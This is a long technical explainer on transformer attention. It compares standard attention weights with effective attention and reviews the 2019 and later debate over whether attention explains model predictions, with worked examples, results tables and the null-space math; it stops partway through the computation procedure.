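# Effective attention or standard attention: which better shows what a transformer uses to produce its output

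## How an attention head produces its output

A transformer is a neural network that represents text as a sequence of vectors and passes them through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now build on it. The transformer's central operation is attention. For each piece of the input, an attention head computes a weight for every piece it may draw on, then takes a weighted average of vectors computed from those pieces. Researchers often read these weights, which are easy to extract and plot, as a record of what the model used. Whether that reading is sound depends on what the rest of the computation does with the weights.

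### From tokens to weights

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and a few special symbols. A lookup table supplies a vector for each token, and the model also needs some signal of the token's position in the sequence. Each layer then revises the vector at every position. The current vector at position $i$ is the hidden vector $x_i$, a row of $d$ numbers. Much of the research on attention weights uses BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built at Google. The smaller of its two main sizes, BERT-base, has 12 layers and $d = 768$.

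After a few layers, the vector at position $i$ also contains information from other positions, so calling it "the vector for *dog*" is partly a convention. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) lists the assumption that a vector still represents its input token separately from any assumption about the weights. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption on BERT in *On Identifiability in Transformers* and found that hidden vectors largely keep the identity of their input token, though not always in the later layers.

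An attention head starts by multiplying each hidden vector by three learned matrices:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V.$$

The results are a query, a key and a value vector. The names come from looking things up: a query goes out, the head compares it with every key, and the values come back in proportion to the match. The comparison is a dot product, divided by the square root of the key length $d_k$:

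$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps them in a workable range. If the entries of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so vectors with more entries tend to give scores of larger magnitude. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the next step, the softmax, into a region where its gradients are tiny and training stalls.

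The softmax turns one row of scores into weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(s_{im})}.$$

Every weight is positive, and the weights in a row sum to 1. Here $i$ is the receiving token, whose vector the layer is updating, and $j$ is a token that supplies something to it. These weights are standard attention (many papers write "raw attention"). The head's output for token $i$ is then

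$$z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j.$$

For all $n$ tokens together, the head's output is $Z = AV$, where each row of $A$ holds the attention weights for one receiving token and the rows of $V$ are the value vectors. $V$ is $n \times d_v$, where $d_v$ is the head dimension (64 in BERT-base).

Queries and keys affect the output only through the attention weights $A$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the choice of which tokens to move information from is completely separable from what information is moved. A plot of $A$ shows which tokens the head moves information from, but contains no information about $V$.

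### One row worked by hand

In an example with three tokens and value vectors of length two, the scaled scores for one receiving token are 1.61, 1.10 and 0.69. Their exponentials are about 5, 3 and 2, which sum to 10, so the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Supplying token | Score | Weight $\alpha_{ij}$ | Value vector $v_j$ | Weighted vector $\alpha_{ij} v_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
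| 2 | 1.10 | 0.3 | (2, 0) | (0.6, 0) |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.2 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.4) |

Adding the vectors in the last column gives $z_i = (0.85, 0.65)$. Token 1 has half of the total weight, but its weighted vector is the shortest of the three, which the weights alone do not show. Its length is about 0.35, compared with 0.6 for token 2 and 0.4 for token 3.

### Several heads and the output projection

A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had 8 heads per layer, and BERT-base has 12 in each of its 12 layers, or 144 in total. In the usual description, the layer joins the heads' outputs end to end (for BERT-base, 12 × 64 = 768 again) and multiplies the result by another learned matrix, the output projection $W_O$.

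Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same as treating the heads separately. Cut $W_O$ into one block of rows per head, $W_O^{(h)}$, and the layer's attention output is a plain sum:

$$o_i = \sum_h z_i^{(h)} W_O^{(h)} = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^{(h)} \left( v_j^{(h)} W_O^{(h)} \right).$$

The second step works because matrix multiplication is linear, so projecting a weighted sum of vectors gives the same result as projecting each vector and then taking the weighted sum. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) calls the term in brackets a projected value vector.

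In the three-token example, suppose the projection sends $(a, b)$ to $(a, a + 2b)$. Applying it to the finished output $(0.85, 0.65)$ gives $(0.85, 2.15)$. Applying it to the value vectors first gives $(0.5, 1.5)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(0, 4)$, and averaging these with the same weights also gives $(0.85, 2.15)$.

The output projection can be applied to the value vectors first, without changing the attention weights. In BERT-base, the projected vectors have 768 entries instead of 64, but they span at most 64 dimensions because the projection is linear. Some models also add a constant bias vector to every value vector. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi et al., 2020) includes this bias in the projected vectors too. Because each row of attention weights sums to 1, the bias adds the same vector to the output however the head distributes its weight.

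Recent models change some of the sizes. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory when the model generates text. LLM Architecture Gallery's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* lists it or a close variant in 96 of 138 models. The equations above still hold because each head has its own queries, and therefore its own attention weights, and its own block of $W_O$. Heads in a group average the same value vectors. Head dimensions have also grown. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) gives 128 for Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, and 256 for Google's original gemma-2b.

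### The rest of the layer

The layer adds the attention output $o_i$ to the hidden vector $x_i$, giving $x_i + o_i$. The connection that carries $x_i$ past the attention step unchanged is called the residual path (also "residual connection" or "skip connection"). A second residual path runs past the feed-forward step described below.

Layer normalization keeps the vectors at a steady scale. For a vector $y$ it computes

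$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \frac{y - m(y)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta,$$

where $m(y)$ and $s(y)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Many current models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which skips subtracting the mean, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

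The position of the normalization affects how a token's contribution can be traced. According to *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020), the original transformer and BERT normalize after the addition, so the attention step ends with $\mathrm{LN}(x_i + o_i)$. This post-norm arrangement rescales the token's own vector and the attention output together. Most newer models are pre-norm. They normalize the copy of $x_i$ that goes into the heads and leave the residual path unchanged, which makes training more stable, according to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025). In a pre-norm model, the $x$ in the equations for queries, keys and values is the normalized copy. Without normalization on the residual path, the hidden vector at any depth is the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added at that position.

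Next, the feed-forward layer multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by another matrix to return to length $d$. In the original transformer, the vector goes from 512 entries to 2,048 and back to 512. The feed-forward layer contains most of a transformer layer's parameters. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* puts the share at 80.8% in Meta's Llama-3-8B.

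Feed-forward layers and normalization act on each position separately, so only attention moves information from one token position to another. (Hybrid models, which replace some attention layers with a different mechanism, are an exception.) *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to trace which parts of a prompt reach a model's answer. It is also a good reason to look at attention weights. If token 3 influenced what happened at position 9, one or more attention heads carried the influence, perhaps by way of other positions.

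### Encoders and decoder-only models

BERT is an encoder, so each row of attention weights covers the whole input, and every token can draw on all the tokens before and after it. This suits BERT's main training task, in which Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and trained the model to recover the originals from the context on both sides.

GPT and nearly all current chat models are decoder-only. Their training task is to predict the next token, so a token must not draw on later ones. The model enforces this by setting the scores for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes those weights exactly zero. Token $i$ then has a row of only $i$ usable weights. The first token's row is a single weight of 1 on itself, and the first token is available to every later row. The worked example could come from either kind of model, provided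 that in a decoder-only model the receiving token is the third or a later one whose other weights are negligible. (The original translation model had both halves, an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation while also attending to the encoder's vectors.)

BERT also inserts two special tokens that don't represent words. [CLS], short for "classification", opens every input. When someone adapts BERT to a task such as judging sentiment, the added classifier takes the final hidden vector at [CLS] as its input. [SEP], the separator, marks the end of each text segment, so an input with two paragraphs runs [CLS], first paragraph, [SEP], second paragraph, [SEP]. Both tokens have queries, keys and values like any other token, and they receive some of the attention weight in every row.

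### Reading the weights as importance

People were reading attention weights as importance before the transformer existed. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added attention to an earlier kind of translation network so that it could do a soft search of the source sentence for the words relevant to the next target word. They found that the resulting alignments agreed well with their own intuition. Vaswani and colleagues later mentioned more interpretable models as a possible side benefit of the transformer.

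The form of the weights encourages this, because they are positive and sum to 1, so they look like shares of something. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, called attention naturally interpretable because a weight has a clear meaning, which is how much a word counts in computing the current word's next representation. They also found that in the tenth head of BERT's eighth layer, the largest weight from a direct object (leaving [CLS] and [SEP] aside) fell on its verb 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for always guessing the word two places to the left. Nobody had trained the head to do this. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes the attention pattern as the half of a head that people can plot and read directly, and the value vectors as the opaque half.

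Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, objected that papers often presented the weights, at least implicitly, as the relative importance of the inputs, without establishing how the weights relate to a model's predictions. Clark and colleagues describe the arithmetic correctly, since $\alpha_{ij}$ is the coefficient on $v_j$. But a coefficient is a share of the output only if the vectors $v_j$ are comparable and nothing else is added to the sum.

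Value vectors often differ in length, as in the worked example. They also differ in direction, so the contributions of two tokens with large weights can partly or wholly cancel each other. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed norm-based measures, which account for the difference in length by using the length of each weighted vector instead of the weight alone.

The residual path also adds the receiving token's own vector to the sum. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) points out that a token's information reaches its own updated vector both through the weight it places on itself and through the residual path. An attention plot shows only the weight. A token can give itself a weight of 0.01 in every head and still come out of the layer mostly unchanged if $x_i$ is much longer than $o_i$.

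An attention head produces its output by multiplying each row of attention weights by the value vectors. Part of a row can cancel entirely in this multiplication, so that it adds nothing to the output. Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention, which is the row with that part subtracted.

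## Deciding what it means for a model to use a token

Whether effective attention improves on standard attention depends on what it means for a model to "use" a token. It may mean that a head gave the token weight, that the token's weight can be worked out from the head's output, or that changing the token would change the output.

A small example separates these. Suppose a head gives tokens A, B and C the weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A and B happen to have the same value vector $v$, while C has a different one, $c$, that isn't a multiple of $v$. The head's output is

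$$0.6v + 0.2v + 0.2c = 0.8v + 0.2c.$$

- **Reading.** The head read three times as much from A as from B.
- **Recovery.** Someone who knows the output and the value vectors can recover the weight on C, and the total of 0.8 for A and B, but not how the head split that total. In the terms of Brunner and colleagues, weights are identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely, so the split between A and B is not identifiable.
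- **Alteration.** Adding some small vector to A's value vector moves the output three times as far as adding it to B's.

Standard attention gives A a weight of 0.6 and B a weight of 0.2. Effective attention gives them 0.4 each, because their value vectors are identical and the difference between their weights doesn't affect the output. Each measure is correct for a different meaning of "use". Identical value vectors are a coincidence, but Brunner and colleagues proved that the same ambiguity arises without one whenever the number of tokens exceeds the head dimension by at least two.

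### Attention weights as sensitivities

The claim about altering A and B follows from the formula for the head's output, $z_i = \sum_m \alpha_{im} v_m$. Hold every weight fixed and add a vector $\delta$ to the value vector $v_j$. Only one term of the sum changes, and the output moves by $\alpha_{ij}\delta$. As a derivative,

$$\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial v_j} = \alpha_{ij} I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix with $d_v$ rows and columns. Standard attention is therefore the exact sensitivity of a head's output to each value vector. With the weights fixed the output is linear in the value vectors, so this holds for large changes as well as small ones. Effective attention lacks this property wherever it differs from standard attention.

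The result compares the effects of equal changes to each value vector, not what the tokens actually contributed, which also depends on the length of each value vector. The more serious limitation is that the result assumes the weights stay fixed. A token's key and value vector both come from the same hidden vector, so changing the hidden vector also changes the key, and therefore the score and the weights.

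The extra effect is easy to work out. If token $j$'s score rises by a small amount $\delta s_{ij}$, the softmax moves weight to $j$ from all the other tokens, in proportion to what they had:

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_{im}}{\partial s_{ij}} = \alpha_{im}\left(\mathbb{1}[m=j] - \alpha_{ij}\right),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[m=j]$ is 1 when $m = j$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by the value vectors and summing over $m$ gives $\alpha_{ij}(v_j - z_i)$. For a supplying token other than the receiving token itself, the full first-order change in the output is then

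$$\delta z_i \approx \alpha_{ij}\,\delta v_j + \alpha_{ij}\,(v_j - z_i)\,\delta s_{ij}.$$

The first term is the sensitivity to the value vector. The second moves the output toward or away from $v_j$. If the altered token is also the receiving token, its query changes too, which shifts every score in the row. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) gives the complete derivative of self-attention, with these three parts for the value, key and query.

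Tokens can rank quite differently by the key's part than by their weights. In the three-token example of the previous section, the weights were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the value vectors were (0.5, 0.5), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the output was (0.85, 0.65). The length of $\alpha_{ij}(v_j - z_i)$ is about 0.19 for token 1, 0.40 for token 2 and 0.32 for token 3. Token 1 has the largest weight, but a change in its score has the smallest effect because its value vector is close to the output.

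Deleting a token is different again. If we delete A from the first example, the softmax splits the whole weight equally between B and C, and the output becomes $0.5v + 0.5c$. If we delete B instead, the output is $0.75v + 0.25c$. Deleting A moves the output six times as far as deleting B, although A's weight is only three times B's.

Both terms in the first-order formula contain $\alpha_{ij}$, so a slight change to a token with almost no weight has almost no effect through that head. This doesn't extend to large changes, because a replacement token may have a key that matches the query well and therefore receive most of the weight.

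### Where a head reads and what it writes

Elhage and colleagues separate a head's learned matrices in a related way. The query and key matrices form what they call the QK circuit, which determines where the head reads. The value matrix and output projection form the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes after reading from a token. In their small one-layer models without feed-forward layers, they could trace the OV circuit's effect on the predicted next word.

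"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" gives an example of an error that arises because a head's choice of where to read is separate from what it writes. A head can read from an earlier "keep" and raise the probability of "mind" when the current word is "in", as in "keep … in mind", or of "bay" when the current word is "at". The current word affects only how much the head reads from "keep", and what the head then writes depends on "keep" alone, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

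They also describe a way to study the writing half on its own, by running the model once to record all the attention weights, then running it again with those weights frozen. In an attention-only model without normalization, this makes the scores for the next word a linear function of the input tokens. The method extends the fixed-weight derivation above to a whole model, and it likewise leaves out the tokens' effect on the weights.

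A plot of standard attention shows how much weight a head gave each token. Finding out what difference a token made also requires the value vectors, and usually the later layers.

### The dispute of 2019

Much of the argument about attention as explanation goes back to a few papers from 2019, and most of their experiments used recurrent networks, not transformers. A recurrent network processes a text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The LSTM is a common type, and a BiLSTM runs one LSTM in each direction. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of the BiLSTM's vectors, and a classifier makes a prediction from that average. Each text therefore has one row of attention weights, while BERT-base has 144 heads, each with one row per token.

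Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should give different predictions. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering, and natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

For the first test, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient (how much the prediction changes with a small change to a word's input), and by how much the prediction changed when they left the word out. They computed the gradients with the attention weights fixed. The rankings agreed only weakly. Kendall's $\tau$ between weights and gradients, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no association, averaged 0.37 on IMDB film reviews and about 0.1 on a task of telling hockey posts from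 baseball posts. When they replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, $\tau$ rose to about 0.65 on both datasets.

The derivation above suggests why. If each vector depends on only one word, the gradient for that word is its attention weight times a factor specific to the word, so the rankings should be similar. In a BiLSTM, every word can influence every vector, and a word's gradient sums its effects at all positions. Jain and Wallace offered much the same explanation. Transformers have the same problem because their hidden vectors already mix several tokens after the first layer.

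For the second test, they kept the BiLSTM's vectors and changed only the weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction, which was often small even where one word had a very large weight. Then they searched for adversarial weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction nearly the same (within 0.01 for classification). For many texts, the weights they found were almost as different from the originals as possible. In one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the adversarial weights emphasized "was", and the model's output was 0.01 both times. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records. When a record indicated diabetes, usually through a few telling words, changing the weights changed the prediction.

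The second test attracted more attention, but it never alters a token, so it is less direct evidence of what would happen if someone did. In the example with A, B and C, swapping the weights of A and B leaves the output unchanged, yet A's value vector still has three times the influence of B's. If a prediction stays the same when the weights are shuffled, that is evidence that nobody could recover the weights from the prediction. The leave-one-out comparison does alter tokens, and the weights did poorly there too, with $\tau$ around 0.30 on IMDB. This seems the more damaging result for anyone who wants to read weights as influence.

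Comparing attention with other importance measures has its own weakness, because nobody knows how strongly they should correlate. Jain and Wallace said they did not regard gradients or leave-one-out scores as ground truth, though these two mostly agreed with each other better than either did with attention. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) later found little correlation among explanation methods in general and questioned the practice of judging one by its agreement with another.

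Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, also changed the weights of trained text classifiers and came to a milder conclusion. Larger weights tended to affect the prediction more, but the relationship was noisy, and a gradient-based ranking predicted the effects better than the size of the weights did.

#### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to the adversarial ones. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for every text, without any attention mechanism that could produce them. An IMDB review averages 179 tokens and the prediction is a single number, so with that much freedom it would be surprising not to find alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

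Wiegreffe and Pinter used only LSTM models and first checked whether each task needed attention. They trained models with the attention weights fixed at equal values and compared their F1, an accuracy score with a maximum of 1, with that of models that learned the weights. On two news classification tasks, fixing the weights lowered F1 by less than 0.01. They dropped those tasks, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it."

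Next they trained a complete adversarial model for each of the four remaining tasks to match the original model's predictions on every text while making its attention weights as different as possible. This worked, though the weights diverged less than in the text-by-text search. On IMDB the adversary matched the original's F1 with an average divergence of 0.41 between the two sets of weights, out of a maximum of about 0.69. Some divergence is normal even without an adversary. When they retrained the ordinary model from eight random starting points, the weights for patients without diabetes varied a great deal from run to run.

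"Attention is not not Explanation" compares the original weights with the adversarial ones by supplying each set to a simpler network and training that network to do the task with them. This network processes each word without access to its neighbours.

| Task (F1) | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
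|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST (film review sentences) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

Except on the anemia dataset, the LSTM's own weights helped the simple network much more than the adversary's did, so the learned weights evidently contain information about which words matter for the task. This doesn't quite show which words mattered to the LSTM, since a list of important words compiled by a person might also help the simple network. Wiegreffe and Pinter also cautioned that the existence of adversarial models should give pause to anyone looking for one true reading of the weights.

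#### Why the task matters

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) argued in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* that the results came from the choice of task. When a recurrent model classifies a single text, it computes each token's attention score from that token's vector and a learned vector that is the same for every input. They argued that attention then works as a gate, scaling each token's contribution up or down, and that its weights don't reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. In tasks with a pair of sentences, the scores for one sentence also depend on the other, and in translation they depend on what the model has written so far.

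They replaced or shuffled the weights on all three kinds of task. The table shows results for recurrent models with Bahdanau attention. Scores in the first two rows are accuracy, and those in the last row are BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

| Task | Original score | Equal weights in training and testing | Shuffled weights in testing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −5.1 |
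| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −41.0 |
| Translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.7 |

They also asked people to judge whether the three highest-weighted words were relevant in samples of film reviews and of bAbI, a set of artificial question-answering tasks. People found the original weights sensible on both. Shuffling lowered accuracy from 91% to 84% on the film reviews, and from 98% to 24% on bAbI.

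These experiments show convincingly that insensitivity to the weights is not a general property of attention. The argument about gates is weaker, because a gate still controls how much of a token's vector gets through, and the derivative with respect to that vector is the same whatever we call the weight. The film review results are more likely due to redundancy. Many words in a bad review indicate that it is bad, so the model can average over almost any of them.

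Vashishth and colleagues were also the only ones of these groups to test transformers. They shuffled attention weights in BERT, on single texts and on sentence pairs, and in a translation transformer, adding one layer at a time. Performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task. They attributed this to how self-attention computes its weights, with a query from each receiving token instead of one fixed vector. So the best-known finding of 2019, that scrambling a text classifier's weights has little effect, did not carry over to BERT, even on single texts. That sensitivity may not hold for all transformers. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) cite work on transformers that learned an artificial language of nested brackets, where one layer's attention pattern could be close to random while accuracy stayed high.

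### Plausible and faithful explanations

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a model's output depends on whether someone wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. A plausible explanation makes sense to people, while a faithful one matches what caused the output. A heatmap that highlights "terrible" in a negative review is plausible whether or not the model relied on that word. The human judgments that Vashishth and colleagues collected measure only plausibility.

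In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) say that a property of the input or the model faithfully explains a prediction if the property is present and the prediction would have been different without it. They conclude that explanations based on attention need identifiable weights, because otherwise one can't say that different weights would have led to a different prediction. This is right for counterfactuals about the weights, but it doesn't follow for counterfactuals about tokens. Nobody can recover the split between A and B, for example, yet that split determines exactly how far a change to either value vector moves the output. Naim and Asher also argue that the weights are more plausible as an explanation because they form a probability distribution, since people find negative weights hard to interpret.

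*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines importance scores as faithful only with respect to a particular model, a chosen family of interventions and a tolerance, which makes the dependence on the question explicit. The scores must predict the effects of those interventions within the tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for the altered states that the interventions create. Under this definition, standard attention perfectly predicts how a head's output changes when someone changes a value vector and holds the attention weights fixed, but it predicts the effects of deletions less well. The training condition is a problem both for holding the weights fixed and for shuffling them, because an ordinary model encounters neither in training.

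### The dispute since 2024

Lopardo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that neither side had definitive theoretical support. They analysed a one-layer attention classifier mathematically and favoured methods based on gradients or on changing the input, partly because attention weights can't be negative. In their example from a sentiment classifier, the word "questionable" counted against a positive prediction. Two of the other methods showed this, but attention could not.

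More recent papers mostly take a middle position. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, says that attention scores can help people understand a language model but may not identify the explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which predicts the laws relevant to a court case, treats attention over the case's sentences as a partial explanation. It supports this by removing the highest-weighted sentences and checking how the predictions change. *LLMs Explain't* is more sceptical, and warns that attention maps can look linguistically sensible even when the underlying computation is not relational.

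Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, present the dispute as largely resolved. They say attention plots are good for suggesting hypotheses, but only interventions can confirm them. They credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with arguing that intervention is necessary, which simplifies the 2019 paper, where researchers are left to choose between plausible and faithful explanations. They also note that interventions can mislead. If two parts of a model do the same job, removing either one has little effect, so both look unimportant, even though removing both would do real damage.

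Changing a model's attention weights and changing its input tokens can give quite different answers about which tokens it uses. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, studied function tokens, such as articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, in decoder-only models. In OPT-1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, replacing the prepositions before a target word hurt prediction of that word more than replacing the same number of content words did, at 16 of the 21 distances they tried. They then left the text unchanged and added a constant to the attention scores of all function tokens, which raised the average attention on them by 16–24% at the strongest setting. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or a small Llama model, a larger Llama showed early signs of harm, and gains and losses roughly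 cancelled out in OPT-1.3B.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens contribute through what their hidden vectors contain, and that average attention describes a model's behaviour but doesn't control it. Their evidence is suggestive at best, because they applied the same constant to every head in every layer, which could help some heads and disrupt others. They also confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while the null results are for distances of 40 to 90.

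## Computing effective attention

In the example with tokens A, B and C, nobody could recover how the head split 0.8 of its weight between A and B, because their value vectors were identical. Long texts have the same problem even when no two value vectors are identical. A value vector in BERT-base has 64 entries, so at most 64 such vectors can be linearly independent. Among 65 or more tokens, at least one value vector is a linear combination of the others, so different rows of weights can give the same output.

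### The size of the null space

If $a$ is a token's row of the attention matrix, the head's output for that token is $z = aV$. If a row vector $x$ satisfies $xV = 0$, then $(a + x)V = aV$, so adding $x$ to the weights leaves the output unchanged. All such vectors form the left null space of $V$ ("left" because $x$ multiplies $V$ from the left).

The rank of $V$ is the number of linearly independent value vectors. $V$ has $n$ rows and $d_v$ columns, so its rank can't exceed either number, and the rank-nullity theorem then gives the size of the left null space:

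$$\operatorname{rank}(V) \le \min(n, d_v), \qquad \dim \mathrm{LN}(V) = n - \operatorname{rank}(V) \ge n - d_v.$$

For BERT-base, that is at least 64 dimensions for a text of 128 tokens and at least 448 for one of 512.

Brunner and colleagues apply this argument to the projected value vectors, $VW_O^{(h)}$, while Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, apply it to $V$. The two null spaces are the same if the rows of $W_O^{(h)}$ are linearly independent. If they aren't, the projection cancels additional combinations of value vectors, and the projected version has the larger null space.

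In practice the rank is often close to its upper limit. In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) trained a one-layer transformer on IMDB reviews and measured the rank in its first head. The rank equalled the number of tokens up to 64 and stayed at 64 for longer inputs. According to *Quantize What Counts* (2025), the stored keys and values of language models also typically approach full rank once the text is longer than the head dimension.

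### Alternatives that are still valid weights

The argument so far allows $a + x$ to contain negative numbers or to sum to something other than 1, and no softmax produces such a row. To show that standard attention is not identifiable, Brunner and colleagues also had to find alternatives that are valid weights. These must meet three conditions:

$$xV = 0, \qquad \sum_j x_j = 0, \qquad a_j + x_j \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } j.$$

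Adding a column of ones to $V$ combines the first two into one. The wider matrix $[V, \mathbf{1}]$ has $d_v + 1$ columns, so its left null space has at least $n - d_v - 1$ dimensions. In BERT-base, where $d_v = 64$, 66 tokens are enough to guarantee that this null space contains a nonzero vector.

The third condition is a matter of scaling. Softmax weights are always greater than zero, so a small enough step in any direction keeps them all positive. For a direction $x$ in the null space of $[V, \mathbf{1}]$, the largest permitted multiple is

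$$\lambda_{\max} = \min_{j:\, x_j < 0} \frac{a_j}{|x_j|},$$

the point at which the first weight reaches zero. Every multiple between 0 and $\lambda_{\max}$ gives another valid row with the same output, so there are infinitely many.

Take three tokens with value vectors (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and weights 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The output is (0.8, 0.2). The direction $x = (1, -1, 0)$ meets the first two conditions, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is 0.1, where token 2 runs out of weight. Going the other way, token 1 runs out after a step of 0.7. The valid alternatives therefore run from (0.8, 0, 0.2) to (0, 0.8, 0.2). (There are only three tokens here, so $n - d_v - 1$ is 0, but that is a lower bound and the duplicate vectors add a dimension.)

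The range can shrink to almost nothing when one token has nearly all the weight in a row. The other tokens have almost no weight to move, so an alternative that differs much from the original must take weight from the dominant token. With the same value vectors, the weights (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) leave plenty of room because weight can move from token 1 to token 2 without changing the output, but the weights (0.005, 0.005, 0.99) leave hardly any because no average of the value vectors of tokens 1 and 2 gives (0, 1).

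In general, an exactly one-hot row has a valid alternative only if the dominant token's value vector is a weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors. This condition is hard to meet in 64 dimensions, where almost none of a few hundred random points would be a weighted average of the others. Trained value vectors are not random, however, and near-duplicates make the condition easier to meet. Brunner and colleagues mention one-hot rows as an extreme case, but many BERT heads put most of their weight on a single separator token, so such rows may be fairly common.

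### The limit set by the keys

Bhardwaj and colleagues object that the proof covers only the second half of a head's computation. The head also has to produce the alternative weights from queries and keys. The score matrix is a product of queries and keys of length $d_k$, so its rank can't exceed $d_k$, but an alternative attention matrix might need scores of higher rank.

To test this, Bhardwaj and colleagues took IMDB reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and built 1,000 alternative attention matrices for each that met Brunner and colleagues' three conditions. They then worked backwards through the softmax to find the scores each alternative would need. Every alternative needed a score matrix of full rank, but the head's score matrix can have a rank of at most 64, so the head could not have produced any of them. They conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than the earlier proof suggests,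 and that they become more identifiable as the key size falls.

The experiment's failure is weak evidence that no suitable alternative exists, because they chose the alternatives at random, and a random matrix is very unlikely to have low rank. Counting unknowns supports their conclusion better. If the keys and values are both known, the only unknown in a row is the query, which has $d_k$ entries, and the output supplies $d_v$ equations. When both numbers are 64, the solutions will usually be isolated rather than form a continuous range.

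This doesn't overturn the proof, because Brunner and colleagues defined identifiability using the output and the value vectors, not the keys. But it means that some of the infinitely many alternatives are rows the head couldn't have computed from its actual keys. Effective attention is unaffected because its calculation doesn't involve the keys.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried to eliminate the null space by giving each head value vectors of 512 entries and adding the heads' outputs instead of joining them. At a key size of 64, accuracy on IMDB was 0.877, compared with 0.803 for the usual design. The measured null space had zero dimensions for texts of up to about 380 tokens. It had more than zero above that length, although 512 entries should be enough for somewhat longer texts. They suggest that words occurring together have related meanings, so a longer text is more likely to contain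 a token whose vector is a combination of others. A null space always exists when a text has more tokens than the head dimension, but it can also exist in shorter texts.

### Subtracting the null component

Any row of attention weights splits in exactly one way into a part inside the left null space and a part at right angles to it:

$$a = a^{\parallel} + a^{\perp}, \qquad a^{\parallel}V = 0, \qquad a^{\perp}V = aV.$$

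The first part is the null component, and the second is effective attention. Brunner and colleagues gave this definition and mentioned that the projection uses singular vectors. Sun and Marasović wrote out the procedure:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition $V = U\Sigma W^\top$. The columns of $U$ are $n$ vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another. Each singular value in $\Sigma$ is the length of the output that $V$ gives for the matching column of $U$.
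2. Take the columns $u_k$ with a singular value of zero. These span the left null space.
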